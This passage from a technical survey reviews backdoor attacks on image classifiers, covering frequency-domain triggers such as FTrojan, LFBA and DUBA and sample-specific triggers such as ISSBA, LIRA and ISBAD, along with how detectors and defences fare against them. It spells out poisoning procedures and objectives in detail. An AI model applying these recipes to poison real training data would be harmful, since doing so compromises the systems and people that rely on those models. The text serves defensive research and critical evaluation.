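The standard tool is the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses. It works on one colour channel at a time. For a channel with $H$ rows and $W$ columns, where $x(i,j)$ is the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ (both counted from 0), Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, give a definition equivalent to

$$D(u,v) = \sum_{i,\,j} a_u(i)\; b_v(j)\; x(i,j)$$

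$$\text{where}\quad a_u(i) = N_u \cos\!\Big(\frac{\pi u}{H}\big(i+\tfrac12\big)\Big) \quad\text{and}\quad b_v(j) = N_v \cos\!\Big(\frac{\pi v}{W}\big(j+\tfrac12\big)\Big)$$

The two cosines describe a wave that goes through $u$ half-cycles from top to bottom and $v$ from left to right. The coefficient $D(u,v)$ measures how much of that wave the image contains. $N_u$ is $\sqrt{1/H}$ when $u=0$ and $\sqrt{2/H}$ otherwise, and $N_v$ follows the same rule with $W$. A channel of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 coefficients, from which an inverse transform recovers the original pixels exactly. Researchers usually draw the coefficients as a square with the lowest frequencies at the top left and the highest at the bottom right.

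A uniformly grey channel of brightness 100 has one non-zero coefficient, $D(0,0) = 3{,}200$, because every other wave sums to zero across the image. A gentle gradient adds a few low frequencies. A sharp edge needs many frequencies, including high ones, because only fine waves can reproduce a sudden step.

The factors $N_u$ and $N_v$ make the sum of the squared coefficients equal to the sum of the squared pixel values. This sum is the image's energy, and a change to an image has the same energy whether it is measured in pixels or in coefficients.

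In natural images, most of the energy is at low frequencies. Earlier studies found that the average spectrum falls roughly as $1/f^2$, where $f$ is the frequency, so doubling the frequency cuts the energy to about a quarter. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, saw a similar decline in CIFAR-10 and in PubFig's face photographs. Their explanation is that colours mostly change gradually across a picture and edges are scarce.

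### The traces of patches and blends

The DCT is linear, which means that the transform of a sum is the sum of the transforms:

$$D(x+\delta) = D(x) + D(\delta)$$

A trigger that changes the pixels by $\delta$ therefore adds its own spectrum to the image's. For a patch, $\delta$ is zero everywhere except in a small block. In the extreme case, the patch is a single pixel. By the formula, brightening one pixel by 160 levels in a 32-by-32 channel changes almost every coefficient by up to 10, with no decline towards the high frequencies. The change's energy of $160^2 = 25{,}600$ is spread over 1,024 coefficients, an average of 25 each. This is negligible next to a low-frequency coefficient in the thousands, but it is noticeable among high-frequency coefficients that are normally close to zero. A larger patch has more of its energy at low frequencies, although its sharp borders still produce some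 at high frequencies.

For a blended image, linearity gives

$$D(\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x) = \alpha D(k) + (1-\alpha)D(x)$$

so the result contains a faint copy of the key pattern's whole spectrum. Zeng and colleagues found strong high frequencies in images blended with Hello Kitty. They attribute them to the mixing of two unrelated pictures, which makes neighbouring pixels differ more. This is plausible for a cartoon with hard outlines, but it does not follow for every pattern. If two unrelated photographs have the same typical spectrum, a blend with $\alpha = 0.2$ has on average $0.2^2 + 0.8^2 = 0.68$ times the usual energy at each frequency above zero. The balance between low and high frequencies stays the same.

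### A detector that has never seen the trigger

Zeng and colleagues examined eight triggers, including patches, watermarks, a blended cartoon, faint optimised patterns and facial features made by a generative network, and found that all of them left strong high-frequency traces. The generative network produces these traces because it enlarges a small internal representation into a full picture, a step already known to cause such artefacts.

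Zeng and colleagues' detector is a classifier that receives the DCT of an image and decides whether the image is clean. The defender does not need to know the trigger, and trains the detector on clean images and copies altered in five generic ways: a white rectangle, a coloured rectangle, random noise, a random shadow, or a faint blend with another image. The test triggers do not appear in the training data. For comparison, Zeng and colleagues trained a second detector on the pixels of the same images. The table shows the share of triggered CIFAR-10 images that each detector caught.

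| Trigger | Detector using the DCT | Detector using pixels |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets white square | 90.5% | 1.4% |
| Square computed from the network | 99.8% | 12.6% |
| Watermark computed from the network | 99.99% | 72.2% |
| Natural picture used as a patch | 99.6% | 10.2% |
| Blended Hello Kitty | 96.3% | 30.9% |
| Faint optimised pattern | 99.99% | 56.5% |
| A few optimised pixels | 100% | 0% |

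The DCT detector caught an average of 98.5% of triggered images across CIFAR-10, GTSRB and PubFig. Judging from the reported accuracies, it also flagged about 2% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 12% of clean GTSRB images. The pixel detector caught more triggered images on PubFig (68% to 92%) than on the other datasets, but it also flagged most clean faces, so its overall accuracy there was barely above chance.

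Detection was easier on larger images. A linear model was enough for images more than about 160 pixels wide, while CIFAR-10 required a network with six convolutional layers. The linear model caught only 28% of BadNets patches on CIFAR-10.

Moving the detector to another dataset mainly increased false alarms. When Zeng and colleagues applied the CIFAR-10 detector to GTSRB, it still caught 99.6% of BadNets patches, but its accuracy of 68.2% means it flagged about 63% of clean signs. Fine-tuning on 100 clean signs and 100 altered copies cut the false alarm rate to about 17%. It also reduced detection of the blended cartoon from 96.2% to 45.7%, so adapting the detector to new images can make it miss a trigger it used to catch.

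### Smooth triggers

An attacker's obvious response is to remove a trigger's high frequencies with a low-pass filter, such as a blur. Zeng and colleagues tried this with random patches and natural images. On CIFAR-10, five filtered triggers succeeded 75.5% of the time on average, and the backdoored networks' accuracy on clean images averaged 76.3%, compared with 85.5% for a clean network.

They therefore looked for a smooth pattern that a network would learn well. Let $g$ be the low-pass filter, $\delta$ the unfiltered pattern, $\lambda$ its strength, and $M$ a rescaling of the result to the valid range of pixel values. The triggered image is $T_\delta(x) = M(x + \lambda\,(\delta \otimes g))$, and the attacker wants

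$$\min_\delta \sum_x L\big(f_{\theta(\delta)}(T_\delta(x)),\, t\big)$$

$$\text{where}\quad \theta(\delta) = \underset{\theta}{\arg\min} \sum_{\text{clean}} L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L\big(f_\theta(T_\delta(x)), t\big)$$

The problem has two levels because the second line trains a network on the poisoned data and the first finds the pattern that works best on that network. An exact search would have to train a new network for every candidate pattern. Zeng and colleagues instead use one clean network that is already trained. For each image that the network does not yet assign to the target label, they compute the pixel change that would make it do so, filter that change and add it to the trigger. After each pass through the images, they make the most common wrong label the new target. They stop when the trigger fools the network often enough.

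With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the smooth trigger succeeded 97.3% of the time, and benign accuracy was 84.5%. After one pass through the training data, the trigger already succeeded about 95% of the time, while the network classified fewer than 30% of training images correctly. But the search selects patterns that already fool a clean network, much like the universal perturbation that Liao and colleagues used. Some of the trigger's success may therefore come from the adversarial pattern and not from the poisoning.

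The smooth trigger was harder to detect, but detection was still possible. On GTSRB, the original detector detected 55.3% of triggered images. After fine-tuning on images with the smooth trigger, it detected 85.5%, and screening inputs with it cut the attack's success rate from 97.9% to 13.3%. On CIFAR-10, a detector fine-tuned on one simple filtered pattern detected that pattern but missed the others. Fine-tuning instead on the optimised trigger, whose images lay closest to clean ones in the detector's feature space, raised detection of unseen filtered patterns to 89.4% on average.

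### FTrojan: fixed waves in the colour channels

The smooth trigger is faint in the spectrum, but people can see it. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *An Invisible Black-box Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, put human viewers first. (They are not the team behind *Neural Cleanse*.) Their attack, FTrojan, needs access only to the training data and works in four steps:

1. Convert the image from red, green and blue to YUV, where Y holds brightness and U and V hold colour, to which the eye is less sensitive.
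2. Divide the U and V channels into blocks of 32 by 32 pixels and apply the DCT to each block.
3. Add a fixed amount to the coefficients at $(15,15)$, a middle frequency, and $(31,31)$, the highest.
4. Transform everything back.

The amount added is 30 for small images and 50 for images 224 pixels wide. With the scaling used above, adding 30 to one coefficient creates a wave with an amplitude of less than 2 levels on the 0–255 scale. Because the DCT is linear, the added pixel pattern is the same for every image, so the attacker only has to compute it once. FTrojan's trigger is therefore a global signal, like the sine wave of Barni and colleagues, but in colour. The wave at $(31,31)$ changes sign at every pixel, which makes it a checkerboard that fades towards the edges of the block.

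At a 5% poisoning rate, FTrojan succeeded on 99.3% to 99.97% of triggered images on five datasets, and benign accuracy fell by about one percentage point at most. *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (2021), an earlier and longer version of the paper, reports a PSNR of 40.9 for FTrojan on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and 37.7 on two sets of larger images. The sine wave had a PSNR of about 25 in the same comparison.

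The trigger's success rate depended heavily on its frequency. On CIFAR-10, it was 99.9% at $(28,28)$, 70.9% at $(4,4)$ and 13.7% at $(8,8)$. This broadly fits the reasoning behind Yang and colleagues' checkerboard, since natural images vary least at high frequencies, but that reasoning does not explain why $(8,8)$ was worse than $(4,4)$.

FTrojan evaded several defences that look for compact or dominant triggers. *Neural Cleanse* gave the backdoored networks scores of 1.62 and 1.85, below its threshold of 2, and STRIP missed 77% of triggered images on CIFAR-10 and 98% on GTSRB. The longer paper also reports tests of three general outlier detectors on the images' DCTs. With 5% of the images poisoned, only 5% to 6% of those ranked most anomalous carried the trigger, about what random selection would give. These detectors had no labelled examples to learn from, so their task was harder than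 that of the trained detector built by Zeng and colleagues. The paper does not report a test with that detector.

Blurring the images worked much better. The smallest Gaussian blur on the training data reduced the attack's success rate to 8.5% on GTSRB and 26.4% on CIFAR-10, but it also reduced benign accuracy by 6.4 and 17.4 percentage points. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) similarly reports that JPEG compression or an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it) almost disables another frequency attack.

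### DUBA: three transforms and a weaker trigger

FTrojan's two fixed frequencies leave two visible spikes in the average spectrum of triggered images. In *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024; not the team behind STRIP) tried to hide the trigger in both the pixels and the spectrum. Their attack, DUBA, also requires only data poisoning. It starts from an ordinary picture, a dog's ear in their main experiments, and uses three transforms.

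The wavelet transform splits an image into a half-size version and three sets of fine detail: horizontal, vertical and diagonal. DUBA applies it three times, first to the clean image and then to each smaller version, and mixes detail from the dog's ear into the second and third levels.

The Fourier transform also represents an image as waves, but it records separately how strong each wave is (its amplitude) and where its crests lie (its phase). DUBA keeps the phases of the altered image and restores the amplitudes of the clean one. The phases still carry the trigger, but a defender who looks only at Fourier amplitudes would see almost nothing unusual.

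The last transform is the DCT. Gao and colleagues note that mixing two images after one DCT is the same as mixing their pixels, so they apply the DCT twice and mix with the clean image on the way back from each. Two linear steps are still linear, however. If the altered image has weight $\lambda$ in each mix, the result is

$$\lambda^2 x_{\text{altered}} + (1-\lambda^2)\,x_{\text{clean}}$$

apart from any rounding. At their setting of $\lambda = 0.7$, this stage simply reduces the trigger to 49% of its strength. Their own tests fit this reading, since the success rate rises from 20% at $\lambda = 0.1$ to 99.98% at $\lambda = 0.7$, as it would for any trigger that grows stronger.

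Finally, DUBA removes parts of the trigger, mainly where the clean pixels are nearly black or white and a change would show. It also uses a weaker trigger in training than in the attack. With a ResNet-18, it succeeded on 99.2% to 99.98% of triggered images across four datasets, with PSNR between 36.0 and 38.0.

Gao and colleagues tested DUBA against Zeng and colleagues' frequency detector, along with *Neural Cleanse*, STRIP, fine-pruning and heatmaps. The frequency detector caught 49.96% of DUBA's images, compared with 91.7% for BadNets and 96.4% for a blended image. Gao and colleagues call this effective evasion because the rate is below 50%, but they do not report how many clean images the detector flags. If it flags half of them, it does no better than chance, but if it flags 2%, as on CIFAR-10 in the detector's original paper, it catches half the attacks with few false alarms.

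### LFBA: low frequencies that survive a blur

High-frequency triggers can be removed by a filter as well as detected. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm*, moved the trigger to low frequencies to address both weaknesses. Their attack, LFBA, changes three DCT coefficients, all in roughly the lowest 18% of the spectrum. The attacker has to find which three to change and by how much, since FTrojan's results show that a poor choice at low frequencies can fail.

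With $\nu$ for the chosen positions and $\delta$ for the changes, the search minimises

$$\sum_{x} L\big(f_s(T(x)),\, t\big) + \big\|D(T(x)-x)\big\|_2 \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

where $f_s$ is a partly trained stand-in for the victim's network. The first term is small when the trigger works and the second when the change is small. Qiao and colleagues call the second term a penalty for visibility in both pixels and frequencies. Since the DCT preserves energy, it is just the size of the pixel change, as they acknowledge in a footnote. It does not make the spectrum look natural. Only the restriction to low frequencies and the limit on each coefficient help with that.

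The search uses simulated annealing. The attacker draws random positions and changes, poisons the data with them, briefly trains the stand-in network and computes the score. These steps repeat as a "temperature" falls to a final value. Standard annealing sometimes accepts a worse candidate, especially at high temperatures, to avoid getting stuck. Qiao and colleagues describe keeping a candidate only if it is better than the best so far, which makes their version close to a random search.

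At a 5% poisoning rate, LFBA succeeded on 99.7% to 99.97% of triggered images across five datasets. Its PSNR ranged from 43.5 to 46.3 on the four colour datasets, compared with 41.1 to 42.3 for FTrojan. But on CIFAR-10, success dropped sharply when Qiao and colleagues lowered the limit on trigger strength, $\varepsilon$, from 0.5 to 0.1.

Their best experiment separates the effect of low frequencies from that of the search. They ran the same search over the whole spectrum and then filtered the triggered CIFAR-10 test images. The benign accuracy in the table is for the low-frequency version.

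| Filter on test images | Benign accuracy | FTrojan | LFBA, low frequencies | LFBA, whole spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gaussian blur, 3 by 3 | 72.2% | 6.5% | 98.5% | 7.8% |
| Gaussian blur, 5 by 5 | 53.5% | 3.3% | 97.3% | 3.6% |
| Wiener filter, 3 by 3 | 71.9% | 10.5% | 98.2% | 6.9% |
| Wiener filter, 5 by 5 | 52.0% | 5.3% | 95.7% | 3.7% |

The whole-spectrum trigger failed after every filter, so the low frequencies account for LFBA's robustness. JPEG compression weakened LFBA more than blurring did, to 75.9% at a quality setting of 50, but it almost eliminated FTrojan. A defender who uses these filters loses a lot of benign accuracy, at least if the network was not trained on filtered images.

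The evidence that LFBA is hard to detect in the spectrum is much weaker. Qiao and colleagues averaged the spectra of 10,000 images and found that those with LFBA's trigger looked as smooth as clean ones, while FTrojan's had two spikes. They conclude that frequency inspection is ineffective, but they based this on comparing the spectra by eye, not on running the trained detector. A defender with many suspect images could also look for a shift in individual coefficients, because LFBA changes the same three coefficients by the same amounts every time, while natural differences between images average out.

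In LADDER, a later attack by the same group, Liu and colleagues keep a population of triggers with different compromises between success and visibility, vary and recombine them, and discard any that another trigger beats on every goal. The search therefore does not depend on how the attacker weighs these goals, as a search with one combined score would. The group reports success rates of at least 99%, and 90.2% on average after filtering and compression.

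### Attacks on several detectors at once

A trigger can pass a frequency detector and still leave traces inside the network. *3S-Attack* (Yin, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2025) tries to make the trigger hard to detect in the pixels, the spectrum and the network's internal features, with an attacker who controls only the data. The attacker starts with their own clean network and an image from the target class, uses a Grad-CAM heatmap to find the parts of the image that influence the network's prediction, and darkens the rest. They compare the DCTs of the original and darkened images. The coefficients that hardly change presumably describe the features the network relies on, and these become the trigger, usually 1% to 5% of the spectrum. To poison another image, the attacker moves that image's coefficients at those positions partway towards the stored values and limits how far any pixel can change.

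On CIFAR-10, 3S-Attack succeeded on 89.3% of triggered images, with a PSNR of 35.7. On four other datasets, it succeeded on 92.4% to 97.4%. A frequency detector of the kind Zeng and colleagues proposed caught 1.5% of triggered traffic signs and 1.0% of triggered images from Animal-10, a set of larger photographs of animals. STRIP, heatmaps and fine-pruning also failed against the attack.

Activation clustering exposed the target class on both datasets. This defence takes all training images with the same label and checks whether the network's internal activations for them fall into two distinct groups, as they might if some of the images were poisoned. *Neural Cleanse* also found the backdoor on GTSRB, but not on Animal-10. Although the attacker can choose features that matter to a clean network, they cannot control how the victim's network will represent the trigger. Yin and colleagues accept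 that the attack is not fully hidden in the network's internal activations.

*SFIBA* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses frequency transforms to build a backdoor with a separate trigger for every class. Each class gets its own small block of the image and one of the three colour channels. Within the block, the attack applies a wavelet transform to the Fourier amplitudes and mixes in diagonal detail from a trigger picture. It transfers only the singular values, which give the strength of each component of a matrix, because they respond more gradually to changes in the mixing strength. It then limits the change to horizontal or vertical detail and adjusts the strength to bring the PSNR between 40 and 42 where possible.

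With 3% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the average success rate over all ten target classes was 99.7%, and the average PSNR was 40.8. The PSNR covers the whole image, but the change affects only one channel of an 8-by-8 block. If the PSNR averages over all three channels, the altered values differ from the originals by about 16 levels, a much larger change than one would expect from the PSNR. The paper's five defences include *Neural Cleanse*, STRIP and fine-pruning, but none examines an image's spectrum. A defence that does would be particularly relevant, since a change confined to a small block tends to spread over many frequencies of the full image, as a patch does.

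### How far a passed test goes

Two of these papers tested some of the same attacks with a detector of the type Zeng and colleagues introduced, and their results conflict. The table shows the share of triggered images the detector caught in each paper. FIBA, an attack from 2022, mixes the low-frequency Fourier amplitudes of a trigger picture into the image.

| Attack | Gao and colleagues | *3S-Attack*, GTSRB | *3S-Attack*, Animal-10 |
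|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.7% | 100% | 99.1% |
| WaNet | 69.0% | 6.1% | 4.4% |
| FIBA | 58.2% | 99.98% | 98.8% |
| DUBA | 49.96% | – | – |
| 3S-Attack | – | 1.5% | 1.0% |

In the first column, FIBA is harder to detect than WaNet, but in the other two, the detector caught nearly every FIBA image and almost no WaNet images. Trigger strength explains part of this difference. FIBA's PSNR on GTSRB was 30.2 in the DUBA paper and 14.6 in *3S-Attack*, so the second version changed the images far more. WaNet's PSNR was similar in both (30.5 and 31.2), which suggests that the two teams also trained their detectors differently. Neither WaNet's 6% nor DUBA's 50% is therefore a fixed property of the trigger.

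Researchers have so far called triggers "frequency-stealthy" mostly because they passed tests the researchers chose themselves, which range from a trained detector to visual inspection of average spectra. A more demanding test would be to train the detector on examples of the attack and report how many clean images it flags. When Zeng and colleagues retrained their detector on their own smooth trigger, detection on GTSRB rose from 55% to 86%.

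No trigger can pass every spectral detection test and still work. A backdoored network that assigns 99% of triggered images to the target class, and clean images to their own classes, has learned to distinguish the two. The DCT keeps all the information in the pixels, so a detector that works on spectra could in principle learn the same distinction. An attacker can hide which difference to look for, but only until the defender obtains examples of the trigger.

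## Triggers that differ from image to image

Most defences against patches, including *Neural Cleanse*, STRIP and the heatmap defences, depend on one trigger working on every image. From 2020, researchers built attacks that give each image its own trigger, so that a defender who extracts one trigger cannot simply reuse it on other images.

### Three meanings of "dynamic"

Papers use the word "dynamic" for several designs. In one, the attacker draws a patch at random from a set of patterns and positions, regardless of the image. In another, a network $g$ computes a pattern $g(x)$ from the image $x$. Even a fixed operation, such as WaNet's warp, changes the pixels differently in each image.

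Randomly drawn patches are not sample-specific, because any patch in the set works on any image. Li, Li and colleagues, in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, call an attack sample-specific if no two images contain the same trigger. That is a weak condition, since two triggers could differ in one pixel and still work on each other's images. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, set a stricter one. Write $B(x, g(x'))$ for the image $x$ carrying the trigger computed for another image $x'$. They require, for all $x \neq x'$,

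$$\frac{\|g(x)-g(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|} > \epsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad f\big(B(x,\,g(x'))\big) = y$$

The first condition, with a positive constant $\epsilon$, gives different images noticeably different patterns. The second makes a trigger fail on any image other than the one it was made for.

Whether triggers that differ between images have anything in common depends partly on how "trigger" is defined. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* defines it as a function from images to images. By that definition, an attack that computes a new pattern for every image still has only one trigger, whose output varies from image to image.

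### Patches drawn from a set

Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, built three attacks with changing patches. In the simplest, Random Backdoor, the attacker fills a small patch with random values and puts it at one of four positions. With $P$ for the set of patterns and $K$ for the set of positions, the goal is

$$f\big(A(x, p, \kappa)\big) = t \qquad\text{for every } p \in P \text{ and } \kappa \in K$$

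where $A$ places patch $p$ at position $\kappa$. The attacker only needs to poison the data.

The second attack, BaN, replaces the random values with the output of a small network that turns random noise into a patch. The attacker trains this network together with the classifier. On MNIST, the patches were nearly identical at first because nothing in the training required variety. Salem and colleagues made them more varied by adding more randomness to the network. The third attack, c-BaN, also gives the network a target class, so patches at the same position can lead to different classes.

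All three attacks succeeded on almost 100% of triggered images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, and benign accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of a clean model's. But a model needs more examples to learn a varied trigger. On MNIST, c-BaN needed triggers on 30% of the training data to work fully, or about 10% when the attacker had already trained the patch network on other images. Allowing the patch to appear anywhere, instead of at a fixed list of positions, significantly lowered both the success rate and benign accuracy.

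The patches are visible, and Grad-CAM heatmaps still highlight them. But Februus, which repaints the area the heatmap highlights most, cut the success rate only to between 72% and 82%, compared with 0.25% for a fixed patch. *Neural Cleanse* flagged none of the networks, but it needs most classes to be clean, and these networks had a backdoor for every class, so its failure may not be due to the changing patches.

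The defence MNTD trains a classifier to distinguish backdoored networks from clean ones, without searching for a particular pattern. Salem and colleagues trained 50 such detectors, and 49 of them detected the Random Backdoor network. The same number detected c-BaN at first, but only one did after the attackers added a detector of this kind to their training as a penalty.

### A pattern that fits only its own image

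The attacker in Nguyen and Tran's Input-Aware attack controls training. A network built like an autoencoder produces the pattern $g(x)$ from the image. A second network chooses the mask, and the attacker inserts the pattern with the usual patch formula. In training, each image receives one of three treatments:

$$(x,y) \;\mapsto\; \begin{cases} (x,\;y) & \text{with probability } 0.8\\ (B(x,g(x)),\;t) & \text{with probability } 0.1\\ (B(x,g(x')),\;y) & \text{with probability } 0.1 \end{cases}$$

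The last line is the cross-trigger case, in which an image carries a trigger made for a different image and keeps its true label. A classifier that reacted to the trigger alone would misclassify the image, so the classifier has to learn whether the trigger matches the image. WaNet's noise mode, from the following year, has the same structure.

The generator also needs a reason to produce different patterns. Nguyen and Tran add a diversity loss, which grows when two different images receive similar triggers:

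$$\min_{f,\,g}\; L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, \frac{\|x-x'\|}{\|g(x)-g(x')\|}$$

Here $L_{\text{class}}$ is the classification loss over the three kinds of image, and $\lambda = 1$.

Without the diversity loss, the generator gave every image the same pattern. The classifier then had to return both the true label and the target for the same input, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at 10%. Without the cross-trigger case, the classifier worked, but triggers also worked on other images. *Neural Cleanse* gave that network an anomaly score of 9.43, above its threshold of 2. Generating a trigger from each image is therefore not enough to defeat the search unless the trigger also fails on other images.

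| Dataset | Benign accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy with another image's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 99.5% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | 99.3% | 88.2% |
| GTSRB | 99.3% | 99.8% | 96.8% |

The last column is lower than benign accuracy, by 6.5 points on CIFAR-10, so a mismatched trigger still causes some errors. The attack also works on larger images. In *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran it on 100 ImageNet classes with images 224 pixels wide and measured a success rate of 99.5%. Accuracy was 83.5% on clean images and 81.3% on images with another image's trigger.

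*Neural Cleanse* did not flag networks trained with the full procedure. STRIP's overlays changed the picture so that it no longer matched its trigger, and the predictions therefore varied about as much as for clean images. Heatmaps spread over the whole picture, which Nguyen and Tran attribute to the network having to compare the trigger with the content. They concede that the patterns look unnatural, and a person can see them. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack Against Quantum Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same three training groups to attack classifiers that run on quantum circuits.

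### A string hidden in the picture

In 2021, Li and colleagues removed the need to control training. Their attack, ISSBA, borrows from steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking picture. An encoder $E$ takes an image and a short string $s$, such as the name of the target class, and returns a nearly identical image that contains the string. A decoder $D$ tries to read the string back. The attacker trains both on clean images with four losses:

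$$\min_{E,\,D}\; 2\,\|E(x,s)-x\|_2^2 \;+\; 1.5\,\text{LPIPS}\big(E(x,s),x\big) \;+\; 0.5\,L_{\text{critic}} \;+\; 1.5\,L\big(D(E(x,s)),\,s\big)$$

The first two keep the picture close to the original. The third uses a critic, another network trained to detect encoded images, and the last rewards a readable string. The attacker then replaces some training images with $E(x,s)$, changes their labels to the target and gives the data to the victim, who trains as usual. To activate the backdoor, the attacker encodes the same string into a new image. The added noise varies from image to image because the encoder has to fit the string into each one differently.

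With 10% of the training images poisoned, ISSBA succeeded on 99.5% of images from 200 ImageNet classes and on 100% of faces from 100 people in MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity photographs. All images were 224 pixels wide. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point. Poisoning 2% of the training images was enough to raise the success rate above 95%. Training the encoder took several hours, but an encoder trained on faces worked almost as well on ImageNet, and vice versa.

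The noise is less faint than "invisible" suggests. A PSNR of 27.2 on ImageNet corresponds to a typical error of about 11 levels per colour value, and the largest change in each image averaged 83 levels. Li and colleagues judge that the pictures still look natural. They also point out that a faintly blended square was obvious on dark backgrounds despite a far better PSNR of 45.8.

ISSBA also got past the defences that Li and colleagues tried. Pruning 20% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer reduced a blended trigger's success rate to below 10%, but left ISSBA's above 95%. The patterns that *Neural Cleanse* recovered for ISSBA were meaningless, whereas those for fixed triggers resembled the planted square. Under STRIP, the model's predictions varied more with ISSBA than with fixed triggers, and heatmaps did not show where ISSBA's trigger was.

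### Training the trigger and the classifier in turn

ISSBA's encoder knows nothing about the classifier it will attack. In LIRA, also from 2021, the attacker controls training and fits the two to each other. Doan, Lao and colleagues, in *LIRA*, write the trigger as $T_\xi(x) = x + g_\xi(x)$, where $\xi$ stands for the generator's weights, and solve

$$\min_\theta \sum_x \tfrac12 L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) + \tfrac12 L\big(f_\theta(T_{\xi^*(\theta)}(x)),\,t\big)$$

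$$\text{where}\quad \xi^*(\theta) = \underset{\xi}{\arg\min} \sum_x L\big(f_\theta(T_\xi(x)),\,t\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \|g_\xi(x)\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The second line asks for the generator that best fools the current classifier without changing any pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. The first asks for a classifier that handles clean images correctly and obeys that generator. Changing both at every step can make training unstable, so the attacker alternates:

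1. Train the classifier for one pass through the data, on clean images and on images triggered by a frozen generator.
2. During that pass, improve a copy of the generator against the changing classifier.
3. Replace the frozen generator with the copy, and repeat for 50 passes.
4. Freeze the generator for good and continue to train only the classifier.

Doan and colleagues set $\varepsilon = 0.005$. With pixel values from 0 to 1, this limits each change to about 1.3 levels out of 255 and guarantees a PSNR of at least 46 dB. An ordinary image file stores whole levels, so each colour value in a saved image would be either unchanged or one level off.

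LIRA's success rate rounded to 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet, and the backdoored models were about as accurate on clean images as clean models. In a test like the one for WaNet, 40 people judged whether traffic signs were genuine. They called 60.8% of the triggered signs and 60.0% of the clean ones genuine.

The networks passed *Neural Cleanse* on all four datasets, and STRIP's scores for triggered images overlapped with those for clean ones. Doan and colleagues attribute the STRIP result to the generator's dependence on the image, because the sum of two images' triggers is not the trigger for the sum of the images. But LIRA has no diversity loss and no cross-trigger case, so its objective doesn't prevent the generator from producing similar patterns for many images. A change of 1.3 levels may also be too weak to survive an overlay.

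*DSBA* (2026) applies the two-level design to self-supervised learning, in which a network learns features from images without labels. One level trains the feature network, and the other trains a generator that changes each triggered image so that its features move closer to the target's. The change must be small, and it must also be smooth and confined to a few frequencies so that it survives the random alterations that self-supervised training applies to images.

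### Redrawing a larger picture

ISBAD, like ISSBA, requires only poisoned data, but its generator is much cheaper to train. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder*, first make an obvious mark $I(x)$ on the image. They colour its edges dark red, colour its corner points, or mix in 20% random noise. (They are a different team from the one behind *Neural Cleanse*.) A denoising autoencoder $E$, a network that learns to clean up damaged pictures, then tries to restore the original:

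$$\min_E \sum_x \big\|E(I(x)) - x\big\|_2^2$$

The restoration is imperfect, and what remains of the mark serves as the trigger, so $T(x) = E(I(x))$. Training the autoencoder took less than three minutes.

On ImageNet images 256 pixels wide, with 10% of the data poisoned, all three marks succeeded on at least 99.8% of triggered images. Accuracy on clean images was at most half a percentage point below a clean model's 86.3%. At a 1% poisoning rate, success was still 94% to 95%, and on faces it stayed above 99%. The journal version, *IsBad* (2025), reports that the attack also evades two newer defences, BDMAE and BTI-DBF.

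The image measurements do not support calling the triggers "imperceptible". On ImageNet, PSNR was about 25 and SSIM was 0.73 or 0.74, worse than the 0.84 of a blended trigger in the same comparison. *Neural Cleanse* could not have separated the backdoored networks from the clean one on either dataset. On ImageNet it scored them below the clean network, and on faces it flagged both them and the clean network.

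However, people can fail to find triggers in larger images. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) tested this with 20 participants, who were first told what triggers usually look like. They had to pick the one poisoned image from each group of five. The test used 200 groups from each of three datasets, two of which had high-resolution images. The participants' answers were statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

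### Is anything shared?

If the trigger differs from image to image, a classifier that responds to it on new test images must have learned some property that triggered images share and clean ones lack, since it cannot have memorised each pattern. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) makes this a design requirement, because a model can learn a backdoor from very few poisoned examples only if images with the trigger are easy to tell from those without it.

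ISSBA gives the clearest evidence of a common trace. When Li and colleagues added the noise computed for one test image to another, the attack still succeeded 23.3% of the time on ImageNet and 98.1% of the time on faces. The "sample-specific" triggers for faces were therefore practically interchangeable. They suggest that this is because faces resemble one another.

They also encoded the string into pictures from outside the training data, including 1,000 images of random noise. The network trained on ImageNet assigned all of these to the target class, and the one trained on faces assigned 99.9% of them to it. Random noise contains no objects, edges or faces, so the networks must have been responding to something the encoder leaves in any picture.

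ISBAD's triggers almost never worked when taken from one image and added to another. The success rate was at most 0.24% on ImageNet and 1.52% on faces, and Wang and colleagues conclude that each trigger is exclusive to its image. But the autoencoder redraws the whole picture, and the difference between the new picture and the old one includes any detail lost along the old one's edges. Adding that difference to another photograph would leave a faint outline of the first picture instead of redrawing the second. The test therefore shows that the pixel differences do not transfer, but the poisoned images could still share marks left by the autoencoder.

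The similar results for red edges, red corners and random noise fit this explanation, although a difference might not show when success rates are so close to 100%. A more direct test would be to pass unmarked images through the autoencoder and see whether the outputs activate the backdoor.

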